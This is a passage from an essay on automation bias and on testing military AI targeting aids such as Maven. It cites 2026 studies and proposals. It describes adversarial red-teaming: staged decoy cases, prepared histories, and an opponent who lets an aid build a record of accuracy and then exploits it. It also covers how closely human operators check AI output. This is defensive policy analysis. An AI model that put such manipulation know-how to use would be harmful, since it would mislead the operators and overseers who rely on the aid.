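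The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore be least alert when an opponent who has let an aid build a record of accuracy finally exploits it.

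Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An operator could also slip the red team's staged cases into the normal queue and count how many the users catch, provided nobody can act on those cases by mistake.

Too much distrust of the aid is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

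### Proposals for military aids

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want independent centres to test American military AI. The centres would compare its accuracy with that of human analysts, attack each new version of a model, and measure how carefully operators check its output at the pace of real operations. In a 2024 evaluation, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has since closed.

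IAPS recommends running stress tests on simulated battlefields and setting purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation. It also recommends that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. That would be hard at the pace Maven has reportedly reached, 5,000 targets in a day. Reviewing each of those targets once, for ten minutes, would take more than 800 hours of work.

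The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and a presidential memorandum in June called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Kane and Chaudhry agree that many barriers were worth removing, but argue that operators avoid systems they do not trust, so good testing would speed adoption. A red team cannot build a year of history in 30 days, but it could prepare histories and decoys in advance, test each new model on them, and keep adding more.

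Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence that officers will not simply obey the machine. In a hypothetical target identification task, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, and a survey does not reproduce the pressure of combat.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) questions how far past accuracy can justify trust. Someone can check whether a model has recognised a tank, but its judgement of an enemy's intentions may still be disputed after the battle. Pfaff proposes measuring how well people and machines together represent the situation, form plausible explanations and learn from feedback. Those qualities are harder to score, and an opponent may stage the feedback too. In an exercise, however, the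 organisers can ask the opposing side what it intended and score the aid's judgement against the answer.
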